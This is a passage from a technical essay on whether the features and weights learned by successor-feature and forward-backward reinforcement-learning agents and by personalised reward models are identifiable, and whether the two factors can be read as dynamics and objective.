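The test used a simulated room in which an agent could drag a square and a circle. One version of the agent received the true coordinates of itself and both objects, and another received rotations of those coordinates. The version with the true coordinates transferred much better. It solved most tasks within about 50,000 steps, while a deep Q-network typically needed more than 400,000.

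However, the agent didn't have to discover the true coordinates, and the comparison changes more than the basis, because the coordinates are divided into ranges after the rotation, which changes the span of the features. A reward for being at the top is a sum of range indicators for height, but it is not a sum of functions of the two diagonal coordinates. Strictly speaking, independent control also fails in this room, because the agent has to stand on an object to drag it, which moves the agent too. The shortcut for the successor features still worked well, which suggests that the condition only has to hold approximately.

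### Features fixed in advance

If a designer fixes the features, they can't be changed to offset a change in the weights. If weights w and w′ both reproduce the rewards, then φ(s)·(w − w′) = 0 in every visited state, and if the features are linearly independent on those states, w must equal w′. A robot that has seen only the hallway, with features (0, 0), and the dock, with features (1, 1), can tell that its weights add up to 3, but (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3) all fit. Visiting the mailroom, where the two features differ, would determine both weights.

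*FaST* (2025) describes a method of this kind for adapting a language model to individual users. The method gives each feature its own frozen reward model and learns only one weight per feature for each user.

Linear independence is no longer enough when the engineer sees behaviour instead of rewards. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) studied how to recover a reward function from experts who maximise reward plus a bonus for varied actions. One expert's policy is compatible with a different reward function for every possible value function, so in an environment with n states, it leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward. A second expert with the same reward but different transition probabilities or a different discount factor can narrow the set of compatible reward functions.

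For rewards that are combinations of d given features, their theorem reduces the question to the rank of one matrix with 2n + d columns, built from the feature table and both experts' transition probabilities and discount factors. If the rank is 2n + d, the reward is identified exactly. If some combination of the features is constant, the rank is at most 2n + d − 1, and reaching that maximum identifies the reward up to an added constant.

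Rolland and colleagues also prove that, without a restricted list of features, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if the environment contains a variable that no action affects. For example, a courier can't change the weather, so one who enjoys sunshine drives the same routes as one who doesn't care about it. Leaving the weather out of the feature list removes this ambiguity, but only by assuming that the courier doesn't care about it.

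The theorem does not support one basis over another. Multiplying the feature columns by an invertible matrix leaves the rank unchanged, so the test gives the same result in every basis. Fixing the features determines the weights, but the choice of features still needs justification.

### Statistically independent features or weights

Whitening leaves a rotation undetermined, and assuming that the components are statistically independent can determine it. Two quantities are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Independent component analysis is a family of methods that search for a basis with independent components. If the true components are independent and at most one is Gaussian, this basis is unique up to order, sign and scale.

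Suppose that people like or dislike each of two features independently and with equal probability, so that their weights are (±1, ±1), the corners of a square. These weights are already white, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1. Rotating the square by 45 degrees moves its corners to (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The new weights are still white, but they are dependent, because whenever one is non-zero the other is zero.

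Fourth powers reveal the difference. Let k be the excess kurtosis of each true component, which for a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 is the average fourth power minus 3. After a rotation by θ, each new component has an excess kurtosis of

k (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

In the example, the excess kurtosis is −2 along the true axes and −1 at 45 degrees, so an algorithm can find the axes by searching for the directions where it is most extreme. A Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of 0, and two independent Gaussian components of equal variance have the same distribution in every direction, so their axes cannot be found this way. If only one component is Gaussian, its axis can still be found, because the other axes determine it.

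The independence assumption can apply to the features across states or to the weights across tasks. It is false for the robot's features, because the only charger is in a place that also has a shelf. With equal data from the hallway, the mailroom and the dock, the two features have a correlation of 0.5, so independent component analysis would have to return a different pair.

Independent weights are more plausible when someone designs the tasks. If the random rewards for the three classes of object in the four-room building were drawn independently, many tasks would identify the three object features up to order, sign and scale. The goal feature would remain ambiguous because its weight was always 1. One can add a constant c to every task's first weight and subtract c times the first feature from the goal feature without changing any reward or making the weights dependent.

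### The theorem on contrastive successor features

Reizinger and colleagues drew on a nonlinear version of independent component analysis for their theorem about Contrastive Successor Features, in which skills z take the place of tasks. Their assumptions in full are:

- The skills have length 1, and every vector in d dimensions is a weighted sum of them with weights that add up to 1. This takes at least d + 1 skills.
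- The change s′ − s in the true state has length 1. For skill z it scatters around the direction z with a density proportional to exp(κ z·(s′ − s)). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian on a sphere, and a larger κ means less scatter.
- Over all skills together, the state changes point in every direction equally often.
- An ideal observer could tell from s and s′ which skill the agent was using.
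- The network scores each skill by (φ(o′) − φ(o))·z, and training reaches the global optimum of a loss that rewards picking the right skill.
- The observation is a continuous function of the state, and different states never look the same.

These imply that φ(o′) − φ(o) = A(s′ − s) with the same matrix A everywhere, which leads to the earlier result φ(o) = As. If A is invertible, it is a change of basis, so the theorem does not rule out the changes of basis that make attributions to single features ambiguous.

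One of the assumptions seems to say more. If skill z moves the true state in the direction z, as the second item requires, then the optimal network has φ(o′) − φ(o) = κ(s′ − s), with no rotation left. But the skills are the agent's own labels. Take a trained agent, rotate its features by Q, and let it respond to skill z as it used to respond to Qᵀz. Its reward is

(Qφ(o′) − Qφ(o))·z = (φ(o′) − φ(o))·(Qᵀz),

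which is what the old agent earned for skill Qᵀz. The agent draws skills uniformly from the sphere, so Qᵀz is as likely as z, and the rotated agent does equally well on average. In the simulator's coordinates, however, skill z now moves the state along Qᵀz. The second assumption can hold for only one of these agents, and training has no reason to prefer that one.

The assumptions are also somewhat in tension with one another. Under a von Mises–Fisher distribution, any skill can occasionally produce any change, so even an ideal observer could not always tell which skill was active. Reizinger and colleagues cite measurements of the learned changes φ(o′) − φ(o) as evidence for the second and third assumptions, but those assumptions are about the true changes s′ − s. This evidence is weak because training pushes the learned changes to align with the skills.

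Their experiments used a simulated cheetah, ant and four-legged robot, with three to five runs and as many features as true state variables. They scored the features after fitting the best linear map, which tests the theorem but not the basis. Testing the basis would require matching each learned feature with one state variable and allowing only a change of scale.

Reizinger and colleagues also varied the number of features for the ant. With too few features, the learned changes could not encode the true ones, but the agent still did well on new tasks. Good transfer is therefore poor evidence that an agent has recovered the true state, even up to a linear map.

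### Sparse weights

If each task depends on only a few features, a change of basis usually makes it depend on more. Suppose reward depends only on shelves in two buildings and only on chargers in two others, and the true weights are (1, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −1). Rotating the features and weights by 45 degrees turns the weights into (0.71, 0.71), (2.12, 2.12), (−1.41, 1.41) and (0.71, −0.71). The predictions stay the same, but the number of non-zero weights rises from four to eight.

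The same reasoning applies to every change of basis. A shelf task's new weights are a multiple of the first column of C⁻ᵀ, and a charger task's are a multiple of the second. For each task to still use only one feature, each column must have exactly one non-zero entry. Because C⁻ᵀ is invertible, these entries lie in different rows, so C can only swap and rescale the features.

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result for tasks that may each use several features. The learner looks for features that fit every task perfectly, with weights that use no more features than the true weights do. Under the theorem's conditions, the learned features equal the true ones up to order and scale. The theorem allows correlated features, so a correlation between the robot's shelves and chargers would not be an obstacle. But it assumes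 infinitely many tasks, and the learner has to know how many features each task uses, or at least the average.

Sparsity can also pick the wrong basis. The robot's two buildings had weights (1, 2) and (1, −2), so both used both features. If the engineer instead takes the two reward functions, shelf + 2 × charger and shelf − 2 × charger, as the features, the weights become (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is the sparsest possible description, but changing the reward for chargers alone now changes both weights.

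One of the theorem's conditions excludes such cases by requiring the non-zero weights to vary enough that any fixed combination of them is zero with probability zero. Weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance in every direction satisfy this condition, but a finite list of weight vectors generally does not when tasks use more than one feature. The tasks must also use different sets of features. If the same buildings always reward both shelves and chargers, sparsity cannot separate the two features.

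The remaining freedom of scale can still change an attribution. In the two-state world, tasks that reward only A or only B would identify the one-hot features up to scale, but changing the second feature's scale c moved the whole error from the objective to the dynamics. Sparsity does fix each feature's contribution to a prediction, φᵢwᵢ for reward and ψᵢwᵢ for value, because the scale cancels within each product. An engineer can therefore attribute both the prediction error of +0.5 and the reward error of −1 to the second feature. She still needs a unit for that feature to determine whether its value or its weight is responsible for the low reward in B.

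When the weights are sparse, the choice of basis can also affect prediction accuracy. In a simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, a regression that favours sparse weights predicted best with the true features when only 5% of them mattered and there were very few samples. Linear mixtures of the same features did worse because mixing made the weights less sparse. With more samples, all the methods performed similarly.

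### Non-negative features and weights

Another constraint requires every feature and weight to be zero or positive. Factoring a table into two tables under this constraint is called non-negative matrix factorisation. The constraint rules out many changes of basis, but does not by itself guarantee a unique basis.

We can replace the robot's "shelf" feature with "shelf without a charger" and keep "charger". The mailroom's features stay at (1, 0), and the dock's features change from (1, 1) to (0, 1). Weights (w₁, w₂) become (w₁, w₁ + w₂), so (1, 2) becomes (1, 3). Both descriptions are non-negative and give the same rewards. A charger in an otherwise empty corridor would rule out the new description, because the corridor's features would change from (0, 1) to (−1, 1).

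The corridor is a "pure" state, in which only one feature is present. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces this idea to the analysis of hyperspectral images, where it means that for each material, at least one pixel contains only that material. If each feature has a pure state and each weight has a pure task, the basis is unique up to order and scale. The pure states require every entry of C to be non-negative, and the pure tasks require the same of C⁻ᵀ. Both conditions can hold only if C just reorders and rescales the coordinates.

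According to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), this requirement is strict, and most data sets do not satisfy it for both factors. A weaker requirement is that both factors are "sufficiently scattered". Roughly, each factor's vectors must spread far enough to surround the widest round cone that fits in the region where no coordinate is negative. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) states a theorem that the factorization is unique under this condition when the number of features equals the rank of the table.

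For example, if the state features and task weights each take all six arrangements of (2/3, 1/3, 0), they are spread slightly too little to identify the features. Subtracting each entry from two thirds of its vector's sum turns (2/3, 1/3, 0) into (0, 1/3, 2/3). Making this change to both features and weights leaves every reward the same and makes no entry negative. The arrangements of (3/4, 1/4, 0) are sufficiently scattered, although none is pure, and the same change gives an entry of −1/12, which violates the nonnegativity constraint.

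Extra tasks can therefore help under this constraint, because a change of basis must keep each new weight vector non-negative too. *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020) makes the general point that a table with more rows is more likely to meet the condition. But according to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), it is unlikely in practice that both factors meet it, and in some applications, including recommender systems, one factor often does not. The constraint also rules out punishments, such as the charger that gives −2.

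### Weights on a simplex

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use a related constraint to adapt reward models to individual users of a language model. They learn B basis reward functions and give each user B non-negative weights that add up to 1. The possible weight vectors form a simplex, which is a line segment for two functions and a triangle for three. The basis functions can take positive or negative values.

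With two functions r₁ and r₂, each user's reward is a point on the segment between them. The same rewards also lie on the longer segment from 1.5r₁ − 0.5r₂ to 1.5r₂ − 0.5r₁. A user with weights (t, 1 − t) on the original functions has weights (0.25 + 0.5t, 0.75 − 0.5t) on the new ones, which are also non-negative and add up to 1. The ends can move outwards indefinitely, even if some users' rewards are exactly r₁ or r₂.

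The answer is unique only if the learner chooses the smallest simplex that contains all the users, and the users are spread widely enough for this simplex to be the true one. If no user is close to r₁, the smallest segment ends at the most extreme user instead of at r₁. Bose and colleagues' objective measures only how well the model predicts users' choices, so it doesn't select the smallest simplex.

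*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the basis functions of such models as scoring distinct styles, like conciseness or formality, but simplex weights do not guarantee this. Because these weights cannot be negative, a model may also need two functions for one style, one for people who like it and one for people who dislike it. Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights, so one function can cover both groups.

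### Interpreting the features of reward models

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, combine shared learned features with a free weight vector for each user. They suggest reading each feature as a criterion that people use and each weight as how much a person values it. But training maximises the probability of the users' recorded choices, and that probability is the same in every basis, so a criterion may correspond to a mixture of features rather than to a single one.

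The experimenters could have made a stronger argument using their synthetic users. They computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and each user liked or disliked each property independently. When likes and dislikes are equally common, the users' weights are the corners of a 13-dimensional cube, like the corners of the square in the earlier example. The independence of the weights could then identify the properties, if the model recovered their span and the weights accurately.

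In one comparison, the model learned 32 features, more than twice the number of properties. After 10 examples from a new user, it correctly predicted about 70% of that user's choices. This is good evidence that the features span something useful, but it doesn't support interpreting each feature individually.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that one can insert R⁻¹R between the weights and the features, for any invertible R, without changing the reward. In practice, they found that either the features or the weights tended to become large. To address this, they start from a singular value decomposition of the users' choices and penalise the squared length of each user's weights. Performance varied more across ten runs when they left out either the decomposition or the penalty. The penalty limits the scale of the weights,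 but rotating the weights doesn't change it, so the rotation remains undetermined by the penalty.

To interpret the result, they gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring responses on each axis and asked it to label the axis. Labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" resembled some of the attributes behind the data. The data came from 84 synthetic users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes, so each user's weights were sparse by design. A method that favours sparsity might have recovered the attributes, although the theorem's condition that the weights vary freely would not hold exactly.

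A singular value decomposition uses other information to choose its axes. The 84 users include every pair of traits from different attributes, so their weights are uncorrelated and equally large on average. The axes then match the attributes only if the attributes are uncorrelated across the responses and differ in strength. Both conditions may have roughly held here. GPT-4 might also find a plausible label for an axis that mixes attributes, so having it label rotated copies of the axes would be a useful comparison.

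The users also have to judge the same responses. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the learning problem as ill-posed without this overlap. The PRISM dataset has none, so they added synthetic judgments until there were 50 per prompt.

### Testing the assumptions

One can object that these assumptions concern the true features, which nobody has, and that the training data fit every basis equally well. The objection is correct about the fit, but most of the assumptions have consequences that an engineer can check:

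| Assumption | What stays free | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Features fixed in advance | Nothing | Are they linearly independent on the visited states? |
| Independent components | Order, sign, scale | Are the recovered components independent? |
| Sparse, varied weights | Order, sign, scale | Are the weights sparse for many different tasks? |
| Non-negative, scattered factors | Order, positive scale | Are the recovered factors scattered enough? |
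| Scattered simplex weights, smallest simplex | Order | Are the recovered weights scattered enough? |

The check for sparsity can be demanding. With two features, a basis lets a task use a single feature only if the task's weights lie along one of two directions. If 100 tasks have weights in 100 different directions, at most two of them can use a single feature in any basis. So if some basis makes all 100 tasks use one feature each, the tasks vary along two axes, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the axes had no significance.

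If the factors are non-negative, the engineer can validly apply the check to the ones the agent has learned. The uniqueness theorem covers any exact factorisation, so if the learned factors are sufficiently scattered, no essentially different non-negative pair exists. But the engineer still can't tell from the data whether the true features and reward weights are all non-negative. For example, the learned features "shelf without a charger" and "charger" could pass the check even if the designer's features were "shelf" and "charger" and some of the reward weights on "charger" were negative.

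Noise makes all of these checks less reliable. Rolland and colleagues point out that the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small errors, and they derive a separate condition for estimated transition probabilities. Similarly, an estimated weight of 0.05 may reflect a true zero or a weak preference.

People's choices also depend on more than their objectives. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a choice between responses i and j by the rewards vᵢ and vⱼ, the attention βᵢⱼ that a person pays to the difference, and a default tendency ηᵢⱼ. If ℓᵢⱼ is the log-odds of choosing i, then

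ηᵢⱼ = ℓᵢⱼ − βᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)

reproduces the data exactly for any rewards and any attention. More comparisons of the same kind cannot separate the three. In a reward model with individual weights, a user's zero for formality could therefore mean indifference or inattention, and a perfectly sparse pattern could reflect what people notice instead of what they want.

Knowing how the tasks arose can provide information about the features that the training data lack. A designer who drew the rewards for three object classes separately knows that the weights are independent. An engineer who can alter the robot's building could change the reward for chargers alone and see whether one learned weight changes or several. With real users, researchers usually don't know how the preferences arose and can't change them one at a time.

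## Whether a basis fixed in training remains valid on new states and tasks

People who hold any of the four views can agree about every predicted reward and value on the training data. Their choice of view first makes a practical difference on new states and tasks. An engineer who fixed a basis by convention has to make sure that her agents still use it in a new building. If she instead compares functions, she has to compare them again on the new states. If she normalises, she has to decide which data to normalise on, and if she relied on varied tasks, she has to ask whether they varied enough to cover the new one.

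### One matrix for every state

A change of basis introduces no errors in a new building because the same matrix C applies in every state, visited or not. Two agents that differ only by such a matrix assign the same reward and value to states that neither has seen. They also do so on any new task, once each has fitted its weights to it.

Suppose that C is the identity in the old building but doubles every feature in the new one. The agent uses the same weight vector in both buildings, so the weights can't cancel the doubling, and it predicts twice as much reward in the new building as the original agent does. Both agents fit data from the old building equally well, so only observations from the new building can show which is right.

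### Too few tasks

Agents can also differ in this harmful way on states they have seen. The proof that all factorisations of a reward table are changes of basis assumed that the training weights span all d dimensions. With fewer independent tasks than features, there is a non-zero vector v with v·w = 0 for every training weight vector w. Then

(φ(s) + a(s)v)·w = φ(s)·w

for any number a(s), and this number can be different in every state.

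Suppose that agents G and H have each learned two features for three states, from a single task with weights (1, 1):

| State | G's features | H's features | Training reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |

H's features in state 3 are G's plus the vector (1, −1), whose dot product with the training weights is zero. Both agents predict the training rewards exactly. G can also express the new reward, using weights of (0, 1). H can't, because its features make the reward in state 3 twice the reward in state 1, whatever the weights are. No single matrix turns G's features into H's, because only the identity matches them in states 1 and 2, and it leaves G's features in state 3 unchanged.

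This ambiguity can be far larger than the ambiguity from the choice of basis. With 100 features, a change of basis has 10,000 free numbers, however many states there are. If the agent has trained on only 20 independent tasks, each state adds another 80, so visiting more states increases the ambiguity. A second task would rule out H unless its weights are a multiple of (1, 1).

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) note in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* that if d features explain the rewards of at least d independent tasks, the features are a linear function of those rewards. They conclude that an agent can use the rewards of its training tasks as features instead of learning features separately. Each entry of ψ is then an ordinary value for one of these tasks. This also avoids the unstable training they found when an agent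 learned features and their forecasts at the same time.

Using the training tasks' rewards as features fixes a basis that carries over to new states. In an unfamiliar room, for example, the correct value of the third feature is the reward the third task gives there, which an engineer can measure. The basis still depends on which training tasks she chose.

### Comparing two agents on new states

Even with enough tasks, the data determine the features only on the states they cover. On other states, the features depend on how each network generalises. Two agents' features can therefore be related by one matrix on all training states but not on new ones.

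An engineer can test for this by fitting a matrix A that maps G's features to H's on the training states, then applying A to the new states without refitting. Suppose G and H were trained only on states 1 and 2, and state 3 is new. Then A is the identity, and the misfit in state 3 is (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1).

Changing either agent's basis does not affect whether the misfit is zero. If G's basis changes, the fitted A changes to compensate. If H's basis changes by a matrix E, the misfit becomes E(1, −1), which is still not zero. The length of the misfit does depend on H's basis, but multiplying the misfit by H's weights gives a difference in reward that does not. This difference is 0 for the training weights (1, 1) and −1 for the new weights (0, 1), so in state 3 the agents agree about the old task but not about the new one.

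The test works only if she keeps the old matrix. For any d states in which G's features are linearly independent, some matrix maps them exactly to H's, so a perfect fit with a new matrix on so few states is not evidence that the old basis still holds. Even a perfect fit on many new states would not be reassuring if it needed a different matrix. The agent whose features double in the new building does need a different matrix, and its predictions there are wrong if the original agent's are right.

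Forward-backward agents allow a second check. If C maps one agent's B to the other's, the inverse transpose of C must map the first agent's F to the second's, once the task vector z is also converted to the second agent's basis. An engineer could fit C on B alone and test it on F.

A misfit shows that the agents have diverged, but identifying which one is wrong requires real rewards or test runs from the new states. Even a perfect fit doesn't prove that both are right, because networks with the same design and training data may well make the same mistakes.

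### Whitening on different data

Whitening depends on the data distribution, so it can pick a new basis when the data change. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a weight of 3, and is uncorrelated with the others. In a new building, its variance is 4. Whitening again on the new data halves the feature and doubles its weight to 6. An engineer who compared the two weights might report that the agent now cares twice as much about the feature, although the agent has not changed.

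She can avoid this by keeping the whitening matrix from the training data. The same matrix then applies to every state, and the feature simply has a larger variance in the new building. If two agents trained on different data and each has white features on its own data, the map between their features is generally not a rotation, so comparing the lengths of their weight vectors is also misleading.

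The choice of data can also change what an agent does. Suppose the agent uses the rule that overwrites the stored task closest to the new one. It has (1, 1) and (2.5, 2) in memory, and the new task is (1, 2). When states A and B each supply half of the data, the distances after whitening are 0.71 to (1, 1) and 1.06 to (2.5, 2), so the agent overwrites (1, 1). If B supplies 90% of the data, the distances are 0.95 and 0.47, and the agent overwrites (2.5, 2). The switch happens when B's share passes about 69%.

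Forward-backward agents are sensitive to the data in another way, because they compute their task vector as the average z = E[rB]. Suppose that B has two components that are white on the training data, and the reward is B₁ + B₂. The training data give the correct z = (1, 1). If the agent instead averages over new data where the components are still uncorrelated but the second has a mean square of 4, z becomes (1, 4). The agent then follows the policy for B₁ + 4B₂, although neither the environment nor the reward has changed.

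Touati and Ollivier give a correction for this case:

z = E_train[BBᵀ] · (E_test[BBᵀ])⁻¹ · E_test[rB].

In the example, it divides the second entry by 4 and recovers (1, 1). The agent has to store only one d × d matrix from training, not the training data. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) prefers to include the inverse matrix in the definition of z from the start, as successor features do. For rewards in the span of the features, z is then the same whatever data the agent uses to compute it, though for other rewards it still depends on the data.

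### Rewards outside the span

Agent H has to do something with the new reward (0, 1, 1), which its features cannot express. Least squares gives it the closest reward in the span, and "closest" depends on how often each state appears in the data:

| Data | Fitted rewards | Error in state 1 | Error in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 1 and 3 equally common | (0.40, 1, 0.80) | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| State 1 four times as common as state 3 | (0.25, 1, 0.50) | +0.25 | −0.50 |
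| State 3 four times as common as state 1 | (0.47, 1, 0.94) | +0.47 | −0.06 |

Touati and Ollivier prove that a forward-backward agent behaves similarly. If F is the best possible match for a given B, the agent's policy is optimal for the reward's projection onto the span of B, which is the least-squares fit on the training distribution. Touati and colleagues point out that, with d dimensions, both kinds of agent are therefore exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards.

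One can call the remaining error a failure of the features. H already has the best weights for its data, and more reward data would not help. Agent G differs from H only in its features and would have no error on the same task.

One can also call it a failure of the objective. H may forecast its own features perfectly. Splitting the error into prediction error and reward error, as before, then puts all of it in the reward error, because the agent expects the right future but values it wrongly.

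Both answers are correct, because the learned reward is a product of features and weights, and the span of the features limits what that product can be. The choice between them matters more when repairing the error. H needs a third feature, such as an indicator of state 3, and must then learn the corresponding successor feature, which takes experience of how states change. The split therefore classifies the mistake as a reward error, but fixing it requires the kind of data usually used to correct prediction errors.

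An engineer might try to settle the matter by dividing the reward error once more. With r_B for the projection of the true reward onto the span,

r̂ − r = (r̂ − r_B) + (r_B − r).

Better weights could remove the first part, and only better features could remove the second. Both parts are the same in every basis, but they depend on how common each state is. Suppose H has learned weights of (0.3, 1), so that it predicts a reward of 0.6 in state 3, which is 0.4 too low. If states 1 and 3 are equally common, the projection in state 3 is 0.8, and the weights and the features each contribute −0.2 to the error. If state 1 is four times as common as state 3, the projection is 0.5, which is below H's prediction, so the weights contribute +0.1 and the features −0.5.

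Projecting a reward onto the span of the features can be justified when the agent knows only z and has a particular prior over reward functions. Ollivier shows that under a "white noise" prior, in which rewards in different states are independent Gaussian variables, the average reward function given z is exactly φ·z. The agent can then do no better on average than to ignore the part of the reward outside the span, because it has no information about it. This prior gives rewards a larger variance in states that are rarer in the data, so choosing a data distribution for the projection amounts to an assumption about where large rewards might be. Ollivier adds that the result generally fails for other priors, for example if every task is to reach a single random goal.

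### Guarantees for new tasks

Barreto and colleagues' paper of 2018 contains a guarantee that covers rewards outside the span. The agent replaces the new reward r with some reward rᵢ that its features can express. It then picks the action with the highest value for rᵢ under any of its stored policies, each of which is optimal for an earlier reward rⱼ. The loss, compared with the best policy for r, satisfies

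loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · ( ‖r − rᵢ‖ + minⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + ε ).

The norm is the largest absolute difference over all states and actions, and ε bounds the error in the value estimates. The first term measures how far the new task is from the span, and the second measures how far its replacement is from the nearest old task. If the new reward is in the span, the first term can be zero.

Unlike Barreto and colleagues' 2016 bound, this one compares only reward functions and values, so it is the same in every basis. They infer that performance should decline gradually as tasks move away from the span.

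If the rewards of the new task range over an interval of length R, no policy can lose more than R/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the bracket is less than R/2. By the triangle inequality, the first two terms together are at least the distance from r to the nearest old task, however good the features are. In the three-state example, this distance and R are both 1, so the bound is uninformative for H and would be for G too. The guarantee covers new tasks that resemble old ones, and it assumes that the dynamics stay the same.

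Touati and Ollivier's bound for a fixed B has no term for old tasks. It is 2/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between r and its projection, which is 0.4 in the first row of the table above, below the threshold of 0.5. But the bound requires a stronger assumption, that F is the best possible match for every task vector.

They also derive a finer bound, in which the missing part of the reward matters less if it changes sign often along the agent's path. With γ = 0.9, a constant reward error of 1 adds up to 10, while an error that alternates between +1 and −1 adds up to 0.53. They therefore argue that features should capture slowly varying functions first. Given good exploration data, the forward-backward agents of Touati and colleagues averaged 85% of the performance of agents trained directly on each task's reward. Either the test rewards were close to the span of the features, or the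 missing parts seldom affected the choice of action.

Barreto and colleagues deliberately tested a narrower case. Their agent moved through a simulated three-dimensional room, saw only camera images, and picked up objects of four types. In one version, the training tasks rewarded the first type, the second type, the third and fourth together, and the first and second together. Only three of these tasks are independent, and the agent could not represent any reward that treated the third and fourth types differently. On test tasks with such rewards, transfer suffered in some cases, but the effect was generally not strong. This is likely because when one type has a reward of 1 and the other −1, the closest reward the agent can represent is near 0 for both. The agent would then ignore both types instead of pursuing the wrong one.

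They also explain why it is not enough for the features to span the reward functions. If every training task had negative rewards, the features could express the same reward functions as before, but standing still would be the best policy for each task. An agent choosing among those policies would gain little from them on a task with positive rewards.

### Agents under changed data and dynamics

Actions can be unfamiliar as well as states. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, removed every leftward action from the training data of a forward-backward agent in a maze. The agent overestimated the value of the missing actions and failed to reach either of two goals. A version that lowered the values of actions absent from the data reached both. In another test, predicted values rose as the datasets became smaller and less varied, even though the resulting policies received little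 reward. The overestimates affected all tasks, so they probably came from F rather than from one badly fitted task vector. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists extrapolation errors as a risk of training these agents on stored data.

New task vectors can cause a similar problem, because F's output may be unreliable for a z unlike those in training. Touati and Ollivier suggest using the new z as the reward weights, trying only vectors like those in training as policy labels, and taking the highest resulting value. They did not need this in their experiments.

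When the dynamics change, the features can keep their basis and meaning, but the correct forecast of them changes. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, trained forward-backward agents on data from many environments at once, such as mazes with different walls. They found that the agent learns an average of the forecasts, which may be wrong for every environment. When they trained on one layout at a time, most task vectors led to the same correct action in a given state, but after training on a mixture, the vectors led to different actions.

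They then tried giving F information about the current environment. One agent received an identification number for each training environment. Another received a context vector, which a separate network estimated from a short stretch of exploration, and trained on task vectors drawn from a region around that context. The table gives their scores in random mazes and for a simulated ant walking in different winds:

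| Agent | Mazes, training | Mazes, new | Wind, training | Wind, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forward-backward | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
| With an environment number | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |
| With an estimated context | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |

The environment numbers worked best in training, where they identify each environment perfectly, and worst in new environments, which have no correct number. The estimated contexts for the ant lay almost on a circle, with the angle matching the wind direction. The four directions held out from training fell in the right places, so the angle stayed meaningful on new data. Bobrin and colleagues gave the context only to F, because giving it to B as well made performance worse. All environments therefore shared one set of features, and an engineer could compare forecasts for different winds in the same basis.

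How far the new dynamics are from the training dynamics also matters. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, trained agents on simulated robots whose mass and damping were half or one and a half times the usual values. When tested at the usual values, which lie between the two training settings, a plain forward-backward agent matched a reference agent in two of three environments, but at twice the usual values it did worse in all three. An agent with a memory of its last 32 steps did about as well as the other methods or better in every setting.

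Jeen and colleagues also added noise to the observations given to either B alone or F and the policy. They describe the first failure as misidentifying the task and the second as misidentifying the state. This way of locating a fault does not depend on the choice of basis, because changing the basis does not change which network receives the noise. However, it requires knowing where the noise was added, which an engineer who sees only a poor return would not know.

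Two further experiments make attribution harder, because changing z alone improved performance in both. *BFM-Zero* (2025) attached a 4 kg weight to the torso of a humanoid robot that was supposed to stand on one leg. With its original z, the robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. The paper then searched for a better z, using an objective that also rewarded keeping the right foot off the ground, and left all the networks unchanged. With the new z, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. For a leap on a floor with different friction, a similar search reduced the tracking error by about 29%.

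The robot's dynamics had changed while its task stayed the same, yet the repair changed z, the vector used as the reward weights. This could work because z also selects the policy, and another policy happened to suit the heavier robot. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports gains of 10–40% from searching over task vectors in a few tens of episodes, for four methods in several environments. So the old z may have described the reward correctly even when a new z corrects the agent's behaviour.

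## Whether the two factors deserve the names dynamics and objective

The 4 kg weight changed the humanoid robot's dynamics but not its task, yet a new vector of reward weights repaired its behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the usual description of successor features, in which ψ captures the dynamics and w the objective. Agreeing on a basis would let an engineer say that ψ̂ is wrong and ŵ is right, but she would still have to show that an error in ψ̂ is an error about how the world works.

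### A feature that is the reward itself

The "dynamics" factor can contain the whole objective, because Barreto and colleagues allow one of the features to be the reward. Suppose the delivery robot's only feature is the reward from the first building, which is 0 in the hallway, 1 in the mailroom and 3 at the dock. The feature's weight is 1, and the successor feature of each state is the state's value (2, 4 and 6). If the designers had wanted the robot to stay away from the dock, φ and ψ would have been different, but the weight would still have been 1.

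This choice can even affect how the error splits into prediction error and reward error, which a change of basis cannot do. In the building where the dock gives a reward of −1, the hallway is worth 0 instead of 2. A robot with features for shelves and chargers has a reward error of 2. For the robot with one feature, the split depends on where the feature comes from. If a network computes it from the camera image, the robot still predicts 3 at the dock and has the same reward error. If a sensor reads off the reward received, the feature changes to −1 at the dock and the learned reward is correct by definition. The entire error of 2 is then prediction error, even though the robot takes exactly the route it expected.

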